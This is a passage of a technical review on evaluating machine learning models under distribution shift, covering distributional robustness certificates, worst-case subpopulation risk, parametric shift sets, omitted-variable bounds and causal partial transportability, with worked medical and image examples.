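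Weber and colleagues compared their Hellinger certificate with two Wasserstein certificates, including Sinha and colleagues', on simulated data with small networks. The Wasserstein certificates became looser as the networks grew, while the Hellinger certificate hardly changed. However, Hellinger distance does not depend on how far apart two inputs are. If every image from a new camera has a faint tint that no source image has, the distance is 1 and the certificate is useless. A Wasserstein ball, as Sinha and colleagues point out, includes distributions over inputs that the source lacks.

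### Choosing the radius

A certificate applies to a new hospital only if the hospital lies inside the ball, and the analyst seldom knows how far away it is. Statistical theory can justify a radius for the narrower purpose of making a ball around N examples contain the distribution they came from. Even this radius shrinks very slowly when the data have many dimensions. *Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) gives the rate for Wasserstein distance as N^(−1/n) in n dimensions, so halving the radius takes 2ⁿ times as many examples. With a billion examples and 12,288 dimensions, the width of the language model GPT-3, N^(−1/n) is still 0.998. *Learning Distributionally Robust First-Order Methods for Convex Optimization* (2026) reports the same difficulty in certificates for optimisation algorithms. Its guarantee covers shifted test distributions within the radius, but the theoretically justified radius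 can be very conservative.

Choosing a radius that allows for a new domain requires knowledge of the possible shifts. This is easiest when only the class proportions change, because Hellinger distance then depends on those proportions alone. For example, if a disease's prevalence rises from 10% to 20%, the distance is about 0.10. For changes in the inputs, Weber and colleagues note that unlabelled target examples could in principle be used to estimate the distance, but they call estimating it from data largely an open problem. The distance in Cert-DG pairs only examples with the same label, so calculating it for a target strictly requires labelled target examples, which could be used to estimate the model's risk directly.

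Mehra and colleagues plot the certified loss at many radii rather than choosing one. A developer can use the curve to see whether a change in training has made a model less fragile, but a user cannot tell which point on it corresponds to a particular site.

### Which distance?

Measuring distance in representation space makes the uncertainty set depend on the model. If a network ignores the background of a photograph, two photographs that differ only in background have the same representation. The certificate still holds, because the model's loss depends only on the representation and the label. But a radius of 0.5 covers a different collection of images for each network, so comparing two networks at the same radius does not compare them on the same set of target domains. Mehra and colleagues found that corrupted domains lay closer to the sources after DR-DG training, so part of the improvement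 on a given target may come from the shorter distance.

They defend measuring distance in representation space on the grounds that distances in pixel space can be too large for an informative certificate. Models trained on digits at five angles from 0° to 60° were about 95% accurate at 75°, but that target was about 5 units away in pixel space, much too far for such a certificate. They also concede that a ball in representation space may include points that no image could produce, which would inflate the worst-case loss. When they restricted the search to representations of possible images, the worst-case losses for WM and G2DM on rotated digits were very similar to those from the unrestricted search. That is reassuring for small images of digits, but they report no such check on PACS or VLCS.

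Measuring distance between raw inputs also needs justification, because changing one input can change another. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Through the Lens of Structural Causal Models*, give an example in which two people count as similar if their education and income scores differ by less than 0.1 in total. Raising someone's education by 0.05 keeps them within this limit if income is unrelated to education. If each unit of education adds two units of income, the same change also raises income by 0.10, for a total of 0.15, which is over the limit. Ehyaei and colleagues therefore measure distance between the underlying causes, which requires a causal model of the data.

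### When the maximisation is inexact

A poor choice of γ can only raise the certificate, so it remains a valid upper bound. However, if gradient ascent stops before it reaches the highest penalised loss in the inner maximisation, the computed φ is too small. The reported figure is then only an estimate, not a certificate, because it may fall below the true worst-case risk.

Sinha and colleagues require a large γ and a loss that changes smoothly with the input, so that the inner problem has a single peak, which gradient ascent can find. On handwritten digits, their setting achieved this for 98% of the training images. But a large γ suits only a small radius, and they acknowledge that their training method becomes a heuristic when the radius is large. They also proved that finding the worst change is NP-hard for networks with ReLU units, a very common design that puts sharp corners in the loss.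 Their risk bound includes a margin for sampling error, which they leave out of their plots and admit may be too large for security-critical uses.

Mehra and colleagues avoid the problem with ReLU units by working in representation space, but with cross-entropy the inner problem is guaranteed to have a single peak only if γ is large enough. Their formula for the error rate is exact, but it requires the nearest misclassified point for each example. They search for these points with a standard attack that succeeds on more than 95% of examples. When the attack finds a misclassified point that isn't the nearest, it overstates the distance to an error, and the certified error rate comes out too low. They could avoid this when the final layer is linear, because the distance to the nearest error then has a simple exact formula.

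Another way to avoid the maximisation is to bound how fast the loss can change. If moving an input by a distance t never changes the loss by more than Lt, the worst-case risk is at most the source risk plus Lρ. Chu notes that this Lipschitz certificate is often very conservative, and that a popular alternative based on average gradients is a small-radius approximation that can fall below the true worst case. To build a different certificate, Chu finds the largest increase in loss that a movement of each size could cause at any source example, then takes the lowest concave curve that lies above these increases and evaluates it at the chosen radius. In a test predicting travel times to the centre of Madrid from 1,000 locations, a computable version of this bound was tighter than the Lipschitz certificate at every radius tried.

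Chu also derives a lower bound on the worst-case risk over the same ball. For the ten patients above, Chu's formulas give a lower bound of 0.29 and an upper bound of 0.70, while the exact value is 0.40. The upper bound is loose here because it treats every patient as if they were as close to an error as the most vulnerable one.

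## What if only some features of the data can change?

A hospital manager can interpret the size of a patient group more easily than a radius of 0.3 in Hellinger distance, so some analysts use an uncertainty set that contains every subpopulation making up at least a given share of the source data. The worst-case bound over this set can be as pessimistic as the bound over a ball around the source distribution, but analysts can narrow the set by specifying which features may change.

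### The worst fifth of the data

Suppose a model misclassifies 10% of a hospital's patients. It would be wrong about half the patients in a fifth that included all of these errors, and about every patient in the worst tenth.

Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, define a subpopulation of size α or more as a distribution Q that satisfies P = aQ + (1 − a)Q′ for some a ≥ α, where P is the source and Q′ is everyone else. No case can then be more than 1/α times as common in Q as in P. The worst Q gives this maximum weight to the cases with the highest losses until it has used up all its probability. Its risk is therefore the average of the highest losses, taken over a share α of the data. In finance, this average is called conditional value at risk, or CVaR, and it has a simple dual formula:

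CVaR = min over η of { η + E[(ℓ − η)₊]/α },

where (x)₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. Every η gives an upper bound, because ℓ is at most η + (ℓ − η)₊ and moving from P to Q can multiply the average of the second part by at most 1/α. The bound is exact when η is the threshold that separates the highest share α of losses from the rest. In the example, η = 0 gives 0.10/0.2 = 0.50.

*Boosted CVaR Classification* (2021) shows that, for a classifier with 0-1 loss, CVaR is the smaller of 1 and the error rate divided by α. CVaR therefore never reverses the ranking of two models by error rate, and adds no information about which is more fragile. It is also too pessimistic, because it selects patients by whether the model misclassified them. The misclassified patients may have nothing else in common, and no real hospital would admit only them.

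Li and colleagues allow selection only on attributes the analyst has chosen, such as age or race. They replace each patient's loss with the conditional risk μ, the average loss among patients with the same attributes, and take the CVaR of μ. Suppose the model errs on 5% of patients under 65, who make up 80% of the total, and on 30% of older patients. The overall error rate is still 10%. If age alone can define the subpopulation, the worst fifth consists of the older patients, and the worst-case risk is 0.30 instead of 0.50.

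The analyst must also choose α. Li and colleagues suggest using the size of the smallest group that the model must serve well. In a dataset on warfarin, a blood thinner, they wanted the model to perform well for patients aged 50 or over of every race, and the smallest such group made up 5% of the data. Or the analyst can set the highest acceptable loss and find the smallest α at which the worst-case risk stays below it.

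The warfarin data covered 4,788 patients, and the task was to predict each one's best dose. Li and colleagues let all the patients' recorded features define the subpopulations. Linear regression did about as well as three other methods, two of them much more complex, even on the worst 5%. But all four had losses there of up to six times the average.

They also compared four classifiers of land use in satellite images. On images from 2002 to 2013, all four had an accuracy of about 60%, and a network trained for invariance across domains had the lowest average loss. On the worst subpopulations, defined by details such as place, year and cloud cover, a model based on CLIP did better. CLIP is a network that had learnt from 400 million pairs of images and captions. Images from 2016 to 2018 supported this second ranking:

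| Model | Loss, 2002–2013 | Loss, 2016–2018 | Loss in Africa, 2016–2018 | Accuracy in Africa, 2016–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-based | 2.78 | 2.84 | 3.08 | 38% |
| DenseNet, trained for invariance | 2.44 | 2.94 | 4.46 | 31% |
| DenseNet, ordinary training | 2.78 | 3.50 | 5.41 | 33% |
| DPN-68 | 2.75 | 3.55 | 5.61 | 31% |

The worst-case analysis used none of the later images, so this was a genuine prediction. But it covered only four models, and Li and colleagues included the CLIP-based one because earlier work had found such models to be robust.

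### Fixing some variables and letting others vary

Selecting on attributes changes the whole mix of patients. A hospital that orders more blood tests may still treat the same people, and an analyst who wants to know the effect of the tests should hold the people fixed. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, therefore divide the variables into three sets. The immutable variables Z keep their distribution. The mutable variables W may change their distribution given Z. The remaining variables V keep their distribution given W and Z. The source distribution factors as

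P(V | W, Z) P(W | Z) P(Z),

and only the middle factor can change.

The worst-case risk is again the risk on the worst subpopulation of size α, but the subpopulation must now include the same share α of patients at every value of Z. (Subbaswamy and colleagues write this size as 1 − α.) If Z is age, the subpopulation has the same age distribution as the source. In the dual formula, a threshold η(Z) that can vary with Z replaces the single threshold η.

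To see the difference this makes, suppose that the hospital in the example tests 10% of patients in each age group. The model's error rate is 4% for younger patients without a test and 14% for those with one. For older patients, the rates are 28% and 48%. These figures are consistent with the earlier ones, and α is still one fifth:

| What can define the subpopulation | Worst-case risk |
|---|---|
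| Anything, including the model's errors | 0.50 |
| Age | 0.30 |
| Testing, with age held fixed | 0.15 |

In the last row, testing can become at most five times as common, so it rises to 50% in each age group. The error rate rises to 9% for younger patients and 38% for older ones, which gives 14.8% overall.

### Estimating the worst case

With two age groups and a yes-or-no test, an analyst can read the conditional risks off a table. With many continuous variables, almost every patient is unique, so the analyst has to predict the conditional risk with another model. Subbaswamy and colleagues' estimator does this in four steps:

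1. Split the evaluation data into several folds, and set one aside.
2. On the other folds, fit a model μ̂ that predicts the loss from W and Z, then fit a threshold η̂ that a share α of the predicted losses exceed at each value of Z.
3. For each patient in the fold set aside, let ĥ be 1 if μ̂ exceeds η̂ and 0 otherwise. Then calculate η̂ + (μ̂ − η̂)₊/α + ĥ(ℓ − μ̂)/α.
4. Repeat for every fold, and average the results.

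The last term in step 3 uses the selected patients' actual losses to correct for errors in the predicted losses.

Subbaswamy and colleagues state a theorem that the estimator's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N patients, as it would if the analyst knew μ and η exactly. The theorem also gives confidence intervals. Flexible machine learning models usually converge more slowly, but the largest errors in μ̂ and η̂ need only shrink faster than N^(−1/3) for the theorem to hold. The theorem also requires that the predicted losses have zero probability of exactly equalling the threshold. Discrete mutable variables, such as whether a patient had a test, violate this condition, so the method adds a little random noise to the predictions.

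Li and colleagues write that the theorem's proof is wrong and that the estimator does not appear to remove the bias from errors in μ̂ and η̂. Their own estimator uses the same correction but chooses the threshold again on the held-out data. However, the leading errors do cancel in the original formula, which supports the estimator even if the published proof needs repair. If μ̂ is slightly too high for the selected patients, the second term rises and the third falls by the same amount. If η̂ is slightly too high, the first term rises and the second falls by the same amount on average, because the selected patients make up a share α. A small error can also change which patients are selected, but only near the threshold, where the choice makes little difference.

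Both estimators become less reliable for small subpopulations. Their variance grows roughly as 1/α², and Subbaswamy and colleagues warn that a smooth model of the loss may miss small regions of high loss and so underestimate the worst-case risk. The method also cannot add events that never occur in the data, so it cannot use emergency department records to estimate how a model would perform in intensive care.

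### A test on a second hospital

Subbaswamy and colleagues tried the method on a model that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Their data came from 278,947 emergency visits to one hospital, and they held out 10,000 patients for the evaluation. They fixed the patients' demographics and disease status, and let which laboratory tests were ordered vary.

A second hospital in the same network had similar patients but ordered tests for 23% of them, compared with 11% at the first. In the first hospital's data, the worst subpopulation had a testing rate of 23% when α was 0.39. The model's accuracy at the second hospital was close to the estimate for that subpopulation and well inside its 95% confidence interval.

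This is encouraging, but one hospital is a limited test. The worst-case figure only has to be at least as bad as the result at the second hospital, so the method could have worked without the two matching closely. The team also used the second hospital's testing rate to choose α, which an analyst could not do for an unknown site. Accuracy is also a weak measure here, because only 2.1% of patients had sepsis and the analysis held that share fixed. A model that never diagnosed sepsis would be about 98% accurate under every shift considered.

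The method also helped to compare models and find the conditions in which they fail. A second model, designed to withstand changes in test ordering, was significantly more accurate than the first on worst subpopulations of a tenth or less. In the first model's worst subpopulations, being tested was less closely related to having sepsis. Subbaswamy and colleagues concluded that the first model would do worse in hospitals that test patients widely instead of selectively, though even doubling the testing rate did little harm.

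A worst subpopulation is easier to act on if a clinician can recognise the people in it. In *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*, Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (2024) added a step that describes the subpopulation with simple rules. They used 60,998 admissions to test a model that predicts when hospital patients will deteriorate. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a patient who deteriorates above one who doesn't, was 0.986 overall and 0.919 on the worst 5%. From the worst 10%, the method extracted 13 groups. The model did worst on patients with both anaemia and a nonspecific lung disease, with an AUROC of 0.81. Training on more patients from this group improved the result.

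### Shifts in a named mechanism

Even when the right variables are fixed, an α that looks reasonable can allow an absurd change. Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022) show this in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* with a simulated hospital where half the patients are sick. Doctors order a test for 73% of sick patients and 27% of healthy ones. A model that uses the test result if there is one, and otherwise predicts that the patient is healthy, is 75% accurate.

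If the share of sick patients stays fixed and test ordering can vary, the worst subpopulation for any α below 0.27 is one in which every healthy patient has a test and no sick patient does. No hospital orders tests this way, so even a worst-case subpopulation as large as a fifth of the data is unrealistic.

Thams and colleagues instead describe how a particular mechanism can change. Let p(Z) be the probability that a patient with characteristics Z has a test. They add a shift function s to its log-odds:

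log(p/(1 − p)) becomes log(p/(1 − p)) + s(Z; δ).

The parameter δ determines the size and direction of the shift. Each value of δ defines one domain, and the permitted values together define the uncertainty set, called a parametric robustness set. In the simulated hospital, s = δ₀ for healthy patients and s = δ₀ + δ₁ for sick patients, so δ₀ changes testing for everyone and δ₁ changes it further for sick patients.

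The original probabilities can depend on Z in any way. Several mechanisms can shift at once. Variables that are not yes-or-no can also shift if their conditional distributions belong to an exponential family, such as the normal or Poisson distributions. For example, δ could move the mean of a normally distributed variable such as age. For the shift to represent a real change in policy, Z must include everything that influences the decision, so the analyst needs some causal knowledge.

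Thams and colleagues suggest showing the worst case to experts, tightening the constraints if it is implausible, and searching again. In the simulated hospital, this went as follows:

| Permitted shift | Worst case | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% of sick and 27% of healthy patients tested | 75% |
| Any δ₀ and δ₁ | All healthy and no sick patients tested | 16% |
| Any δ₀, with δ₁ between −1 and 1 | Nobody tested | 50% |
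| δ₀ between −1.05 and 1.05, with δ₁ = 0 | 49% of sick and 11% of healthy patients tested | 69% |

The final constraint allows the overall testing rate to fall from 50% to 30%. The model is the same in every row, so the constraints account for the whole difference between 16% and 69%. It is easier for experts to judge whether a hospital might cut its testing by 20 percentage points than to judge a distance or a value of α. But they could tighten the constraints until the model looks safe, so they should base the constraints on knowledge of hospitals and not on the accuracy figure.

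### Finding the worst parameter

For any given δ, an analyst can estimate the risk by reweighting the source data:

R(δ) = E[w ℓ], where w = P_δ(W | Z)/P(W | Z).

In the last row of the table, testing among sick patients falls from 73% to 49%. A sick patient with a test therefore has a weight of 0.49/0.73, or about 0.67, and one without a test has a weight of 0.51/0.27, or about 1.9. If the shift is large, a few cases can have very large weights, and the estimate becomes very noisy. The worst δ is also hard to find because the reweighted risk can have many local peaks.

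Thams and colleagues therefore approximate the risk near the source with a quadratic:

R(δ) ≈ R(0) + δᵀG + ½ δᵀHδ.

G contains the slopes of the risk at δ = 0, and H contains its curvatures. Both are averages over the source data, so the analyst can estimate them without any weights. For a yes-or-no variable W whose log-odds shift by the same δ for everyone,

G = E[cov(ℓ, W | Z)] and H = E[cov(ℓ, (W − E[W | Z])² | Z)].

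If tested patients have higher losses than otherwise similar patients without a test, G is positive, and more testing raises the risk. Maximising the quadratic over δ within a distance λ of zero is a standard problem that fast algorithms can solve exactly.

The quadratic approximation is good only for small shifts. In the simulated hospital, the error rate is 25.2% before any shift. At δ₀ = −1.05, the approximation gives 31.8%, close to the true value of 31.2%. At δ₀ = −5, it gives an impossible 129%, while the true value is 49%.

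Thams and colleagues tested the method on a classifier that predicts gender from artificial images of faces. They had trained the image generator on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and could set attributes such as baldness, glasses and lipstick. The shift had 31 parameters. They searched for the worst one using 1,000 images, generated new images from the shifted distribution to measure the true accuracy, and repeated this 100 times. Without a shift, the accuracy was 91.2%. The table gives average accuracies for shifts found with the quadratic and by maximising the reweighted risk directly:

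| λ | Quadratic search: true accuracy | Estimate from quadratic | Estimate from reweighting | Reweighted search: true accuracy | Estimate from reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87.4% | 86.3% | 86.3% | 88.9% | 82.1% |
| 4 | 81.2% | 79.8% | 79.5% | 83.0% | 67.0% |
| 6 | 73.6% | 71.1% | 71.5% | 74.6% | 46.3% |
| 8 | 68.1% | 60.1% | 65.8% | 67.0% | 26.4% |
| 10 | 64.8% | 46.6% | 62.5% | 59.6% | 13.0% |

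At λ = 2, the quadratic search found the more damaging shift in 96% of the runs and took 0.01 seconds instead of 2.14. One typical shift raised the probability that an older woman was bald from 5% to 11%, among other changes. It lowered accuracy more than any of 400 random shifts of the same size.

Reweighting gave good estimates for shifts found with the quadratic, even at λ = 10, but it greatly exaggerated the damage from shifts found by reweighting. The reweighting search chose parameters that happened to give large weights to errors in the sample, and then scored them on the same sample. Searching with the quadratic and scoring by reweighting worked best. But for the largest shifts, the reweighting search found shifts with lower true accuracy, so neither search reliably finds the worst case.

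The true risk at any permitted δ is a lower bound on worst-case risk. The quadratic approximation can be wrong in either direction, so its maximum is not guaranteed to be a lower or an upper bound. The method covers only the mechanisms that the analyst names and the variables in the data. In the face experiment, it could model baldness becoming more common, but not a change in how bald people looked in photographs.

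### Changes in variables nobody recorded

Domains may differ in important ways that the data don't record. For example, two collections of online comments may differ in who wrote them. When a language model represents a text as a list of numbers, that list may also leave out information that a human reader would notice.

In *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) start with labelled source texts and unlabelled target texts, and estimate the target risk from the representations alone. Their estimate combines reweighting with a prediction of the loss, and would be correct if the representation captured every relevant difference between the domains. They bound the error that arises when it misses some of these differences.

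Let g be the expected loss given everything relevant, and let w be the ratio of target to source probability given everything relevant. Let gₛ and wₛ be the versions that use only the representation. The target risk R then differs from the estimate Rₛ by

R − Rₛ = E[(g − gₛ)(w − wₛ)], averaged over the source.

An omitted variable therefore causes bias only if it helps to predict the loss and also differs between the domains. This leads to the bound

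R ≤ Rₛ + ρ C_Y C_D σ ν.

The data determine the last two factors:

- σ² is the average squared error when gₛ predicts the loss.
- ν² is the average of wₛ², which is larger when the two domains look more different.

The analyst has to assume values for the other three:

- C_Y² is the share of σ² that the omitted variables would explain.
- C_D² is the proportion by which they would increase ν².
- ρ is the size of the correlation between g − gₛ and w − wₛ, and 1 is the most cautious choice.

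Lin and colleagues define ρ as the squared correlation, but the derivation needs the correlation itself, and squaring it would make the bound too low.

Suppose the estimated error rate is 0.20, σ is 0.4 and ν is 1.25. If the omitted variables would explain 9% of the remaining variation in the loss and increase ν² by 16%, then C_Y is 0.3 and C_D is 0.4. With ρ = 1, the margin is 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 1.25 = 0.06, so the target risk is between 0.14 and 0.26. The risk is partially identified, meaning that the data and assumptions narrow it to a range but do not fix its value.

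Apart from sampling error, the risk is at most 0.26 in every target domain where the omitted variables are no stronger than assumed. This bound also assumes that the expected loss given all relevant variables is the same in both domains, and that every kind of case in the target can occur in the source.

Lin and colleagues suggest choosing a plausible strength by hiding some of the known features and measuring how much they matter, or by comparing the representation with a richer one. This makes the assumption less arbitrary, but unrecorded variables could still be stronger than the ones the analyst can hide.

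Labels from a target give more direct evidence, because the analyst can measure the true risk there and raise the assumed strength until the bound reaches it. If the estimate was too optimistic, the product ρC_YC_D for that target must be (R − Rₛ)/(σν). The labels do not determine the three factors separately, and another target could have stronger omitted variables.

Lin and colleagues did this for OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1 on competition mathematics. The source was the MATH problem set, and the targets were two altered versions of it. One changed surface details such as the numbers, and the other changed the logic needed for the solution. The ordinary estimate was too optimistic for both, especially when the logic had changed. The inferred strength of the omitted variables was also much greater in that case.

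Lin and colleagues repeated the analysis with different ways of representing the problems, from simple word lists to GPT-4.1 itself. For the problems with new logic, GPT-4.1 gave the lowest upper limit on the strength of the omitted variables. Most of the others gave a ν² close to 1, the value for two identical domains, so they barely distinguished these problems from the originals. However, ν is in the denominator of the inferred strength, so a representation that separates the domains more sharply gives a lower limit even if its estimate of the risk is no better. One word list produced a negative ν², which is impossible for an average of squares. Lin and colleagues think this may mean that the target contained cases with no counterpart in the source, in which case the bound does not apply.

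They also trained small models to minimise the bound. In a test with product reviews, they constructed the labels from ten known features and hid some of them, so they knew how strong the hidden features were. The stronger these were, the more the new method improved on ordinary adjustment. With real labels, the best assumed value of ρC_YC_D was about 0.8 for a task on the emotional tone of sentences and about 0.06 for detecting hate speech on a new website, and performance declined above those values. They differ by a factor of more than ten, so a value that suits one pair of domains may be far too cautious, or not cautious enough, for another.

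## How can a causal model be used to search for the worst domain?

Thams and colleagues limit how far a named mechanism can change, so an expert has to judge the size of the shift. Jalaldoust and colleagues need to know only which mechanisms may change, and they allow those to change in any way. Their uncertainty set contains every target domain that fits these assumptions and the source data. They search this set for the domain where a given classifier does worst, and train new classifiers on the domains they find.

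### Structural causal models and selection diagrams

In a structural causal model, each observed variable is a function of other variables and unobserved noise. The function and the distribution of its noise make up the variable's mechanism. Together the mechanisms determine a joint distribution over all the variables, so each model describes one domain.

In the coloured-digits task, one mechanism produces a greyscale image, a second labels it, with some errors, a third chooses a colour according to the label, and a fourth applies that colour to the image. A causal diagram has an arrow from each variable to the ones it directly affects. Here, arrows run from the greyscale image to the label, from the label to the colour, and from both the colour and the greyscale image to the coloured image. If the same unobserved noise (a hidden common cause) affects two variables, a two-headed arrow joins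 them.

A selection diagram adds a node for each source domain, with an arrow to every variable whose mechanism may differ between that source and the target. For the coloured digits, these arrows point only to colour. An arrow permits a difference without requiring one, so an unnecessary arrow can only make an upper bound looser. A missing arrow is an assumption that the mechanism is the same in both domains, and the bound may be wrong if it differs.

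Under covariate shift, only the mechanism for the inputs can change, and the inputs and the label have no hidden common cause. If they do have one, P(y|x) can change even when the label's mechanism stays the same. Suppose doctors order a test for patients who look ill, and the records omit how the patients looked. At a hospital that tests everyone, having had the test is no longer a sign of illness, even though the disease develops in the same way.

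### Partial transportability

A target quantity is transportable if the source distributions and the selection diagram determine its value. A classifier's risk is often not transportable, because many target domains fit the same data and diagram. Jalaldoust and colleagues call the risk partially transportable if the same information gives an upper bound q on the risk that holds in all of these domains. The lowest such q is the worst-case risk over these domains, and they call a bound tight if it equals this value.

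This set differs in shape from a ball around the source data. Changing one mechanism can produce a distribution that is consistent with the diagram but very far from every source by the usual measures of distance.

### A two-variable example

When all the variables are discrete, the search can become an ordinary optimisation problem. Jalaldoust and colleagues give an example with one binary feature X, a binary label Y and a hidden common cause. The classifier always predicts the opposite of X, and its error rate, calculated from their equations, is 9.5% in the first source domain and about 5% in the second. The target domain shares the mechanism for Y with the first source and the mechanism for X with the second.

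Whatever the hidden noise is, its effect on a case comes down to two things: the value of X, and the rule that turns X into Y. There are only four possible rules: Y is always 0, Y is always 1, Y copies X, or Y is the opposite of X. Two values of X and four rules make eight kinds of case. The unknowns are the shares of these eight kinds in each of the three domains, or 24 numbers in all. They must satisfy the following constraints:

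- In each domain, the shares are non-negative and add up to 1.
- In each source, they reproduce the observed frequencies of X and Y.
- The four rules are as common in the target as in the first source, because these domains share the mechanism for Y.
- X = 1 is as common in the target as in the second source, where its frequency is 14%.

The objective is to maximise the share of target cases in which Y equals X, since these are the classifier's errors. Both the objective and the constraints are linear, so the problem is a linear programme.

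It is small enough to solve by hand. In the first source, the frequencies are as follows, and each combination is compatible with two of the rules:

| X | Y | Frequency in the first source | Possible rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.75% | Always 0, or copy |
| 0 | 1 | 18.25% | Always 1, or opposite |
| 1 | 0 | 72.25% | Always 0, or opposite |
| 1 | 1 | 4.75% | Always 1, or copy |

These data fit two explanations equally well. The more obvious one is that X usually makes Y take the opposite value. In the other, X never has this effect. Y is 0 regardless of X in 72.25% of cases, 1 regardless of X in 18.25%, and equal to X in 9.5%. The classifier would still look accurate in the first source, because the hidden cause there happens to give X = 1 to the first group and X = 0 to the second.

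In the target domain, the hidden cause can assign X differently, as long as X is 1 in 14% of cases. The worst assignment puts all of those cases in the group whose label is always 1. The classifier is then wrong about the 72.25% of cases whose label is always 0, the 9.5% whose label copies X, and 14 percentage points of the remaining 18.25%, which gives an error rate of 95.75%.

No compatible target is worse. At least 18.25% of cases must follow the "always 1" or "opposite" rule, and the classifier is right about all of these except the "always 1" cases with X = 1, which make up at most 14% of the target. It is therefore right about at least 4.25% of cases.

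The second source shares the mechanism for X, but it does not help much because its mechanism for Y may be different. Its data therefore cannot show how the hidden cause links X to the target's mechanism for Y.

Jalaldoust and colleagues prove that this approach gives the tight upper bound for any set of discrete variables, given the exact source distributions and a correct diagram. But a binary label with k binary causes has 2^(2^k) possible rules, which is 4 for one cause and about 4.3 billion for five. In slides on the work, Jalaldoust and colleagues call the approach intractable in practice.

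### Neural-TR

Their alternative, Neural-TR, replaces the list of rules with neural networks. Each variable has its own network, which takes the variable's direct causes and some random numbers as input and produces a value. Variables with a hidden common cause receive the same random number. This design, called a neural causal model, can represent the same distributions as a structural causal model if the networks are large enough. The algorithm works as follows:

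1. Keep only the label, the features that the classifier uses, and the variables that affect them.
2. Divide these into groups, so that variables linked by hidden common causes are in the same group.
3. If one source shares all of a group's mechanisms with the target, train a generative model of that group on the source's data and leave it fixed.
4. For each remaining group, build networks for every source and for the target. Where the diagram says that two domains share a mechanism, use the same weights in both.
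5. Adjust the weights by gradient ascent to maximise the classifier's loss in the target, plus a constant Λ times the log-likelihood of the source data.
6. Return the highest loss found and the target model that produced it.

The likelihood term in step 5 keeps the models consistent with the source data. Step 3 shrinks the search and lets analysts use any good generative model they already have. Because the target model can generate examples, Neural-TR can serve as an adversary that produces new domains as well as estimate risk.

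In theory, the result is a tight upper bound on the classifier's risk in the target domain. The proof requires unlimited source data, sufficiently large networks, a very large Λ and the global maximum of the objective. Gradient ascent can stop at a lower local maximum, in which case the reported loss is below the true worst-case risk.

If the target model satisfies all the constraints, its risk is a valid lower bound on worst-case risk, because the risk on any admissible domain is. With a finite Λ, the search can trade a slightly worse fit to the sources for a higher loss. It may then report a domain that the data rule out, and the reported risk could exceed the true worst-case risk. An analyst should therefore check how well the models fit held-out source data before treating the result as a lower or upper bound.

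### Checking the search on known cases

Jalaldoust and colleagues tested Neural-TR on simulations small enough for us to work out the exact answer. One has ten binary causes, a hidden variable U that is 1 in 20% of cases, and two further features:

- The label Y is 1 if an odd number of the causes are 1, and U = 1 reverses it.
- The feature W is a copy of U, with occasional errors.
- The feature Z equals Y in 90% of cases and W in the other 10%.

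The mechanisms for the causes and for W may differ between domains. The earlier comparison of errors on two sources and one target used three classifiers. The one with low source error predicts the label from the causes and W, the one with stable error uses only the causes, and the one with both properties predicts that Y equals Z.

Neural-TR estimated the first classifier's worst-case error at 90%, but the true figure is 100%. The selection diagram has an arrow to W, so W's mechanism can change in any way, including one that sets W to the opposite of U. The classifier uses W as a stand-in for U, so it would be wrong every time in that domain. The domain is consistent with the diagram because the mechanisms for Y and Z don't change.

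The third classifier can be wrong only in the 10% of cases where Z copies W. If the causes are all 0, Y equals U. If W is also the opposite of U, the classifier is wrong in all of those cases, so its error rate is 10%. The slides give the same figure as an upper bound, but the search found only 5%. The second classifier's error rate is 20% in every compatible domain.

In the two-variable example the gap is far larger:

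| Classifier | Worst-case error found by the search | Exact value |
|---|---|---|
| Ten causes: uses the causes and W | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Ten causes: predicts that Y equals Z | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Two variables: predicts the opposite of X | 0.18 | 0.96 |

The exact values are suprema because the theory requires every combination of values to have positive probability. The slides swap the roles of the two sources in the last example, but this does not explain the difference, because the exact value is still 0.91 after the swap.

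The errors don't change the order of the three classifiers with ten causes, but they do change the conclusion in the two-variable example. The classifier's true worst-case error there is 0.96, which is higher than the 0.50 that a coin toss would give in every domain. Jalaldoust and colleagues take the result of 0.18 as confirmation that the classifier does well even in the worst case.

Part of the shortfall may come from averaging the runs. The search was repeated from ten random starting points, and the plot shows the average result. If every run finds an admissible domain, each result is a lower bound on worst-case risk, so the highest is the most informative and averaging loses information.

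They also tried a Bayesian method that samples models in proportion to their plausibility given the data and a prior. They prove that the upper end of the full range of plausible risks is a valid upper bound for any amount of data. In practice, they drew 10,000 samples, and the highest risk in a finite sample can easily be lower than that upper end. They report that the two methods agree, but this is a weak check because both can underestimate the worst-case risk.

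Two further simulations used medical scenarios. In one, the mechanism for smoking could change, and three predictors of lung cancer all kept a mean squared error of about 0.4. The paper describes this as stable, though a constant prediction of one half would have a lower error, 0.25. In the other, the mechanism for blood pressure could change, and only a predictor based on a symptom of Alzheimer's disease did better than chance.

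### Causal Robust Optimisation

Neural-TR evaluates a fixed classifier. To find the classifier with the lowest worst-case risk, Jalaldoust and colleagues use it repeatedly in a procedure called Causal Robust Optimisation (CRO):

1. Start with any classifier and use Neural-TR to find a target domain where it does badly.
2. Generate data from this domain and add them to a collection, which is empty at first.
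3. Train a classifier to minimise its highest risk on any domain in the collection.
4. Run Neural-TR on the new classifier.
5. If its risk on the new domain exceeds its highest risk in the collection by more than a tolerance δ, return to step 2. Otherwise, stop.

Step 3 is group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which trains a model to minimise its highest risk over a list of domains. The list usually consists of the source domains, so group DRO protects against mixtures of them. CRO instead uses generated target domains, which can lie well outside the range of the sources.

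With discrete variables and an exact Neural-TR, CRO stops after finitely many rounds with a classifier whose worst-case risk is within δ of the minimax risk. The classifier minimises the highest risk across the collection of domains, and this minimum is no greater than the minimax risk because every domain in the collection is an admissible target. When CRO stops, the classifier's worst-case risk over all admissible targets is at most δ above its highest risk in the collection.

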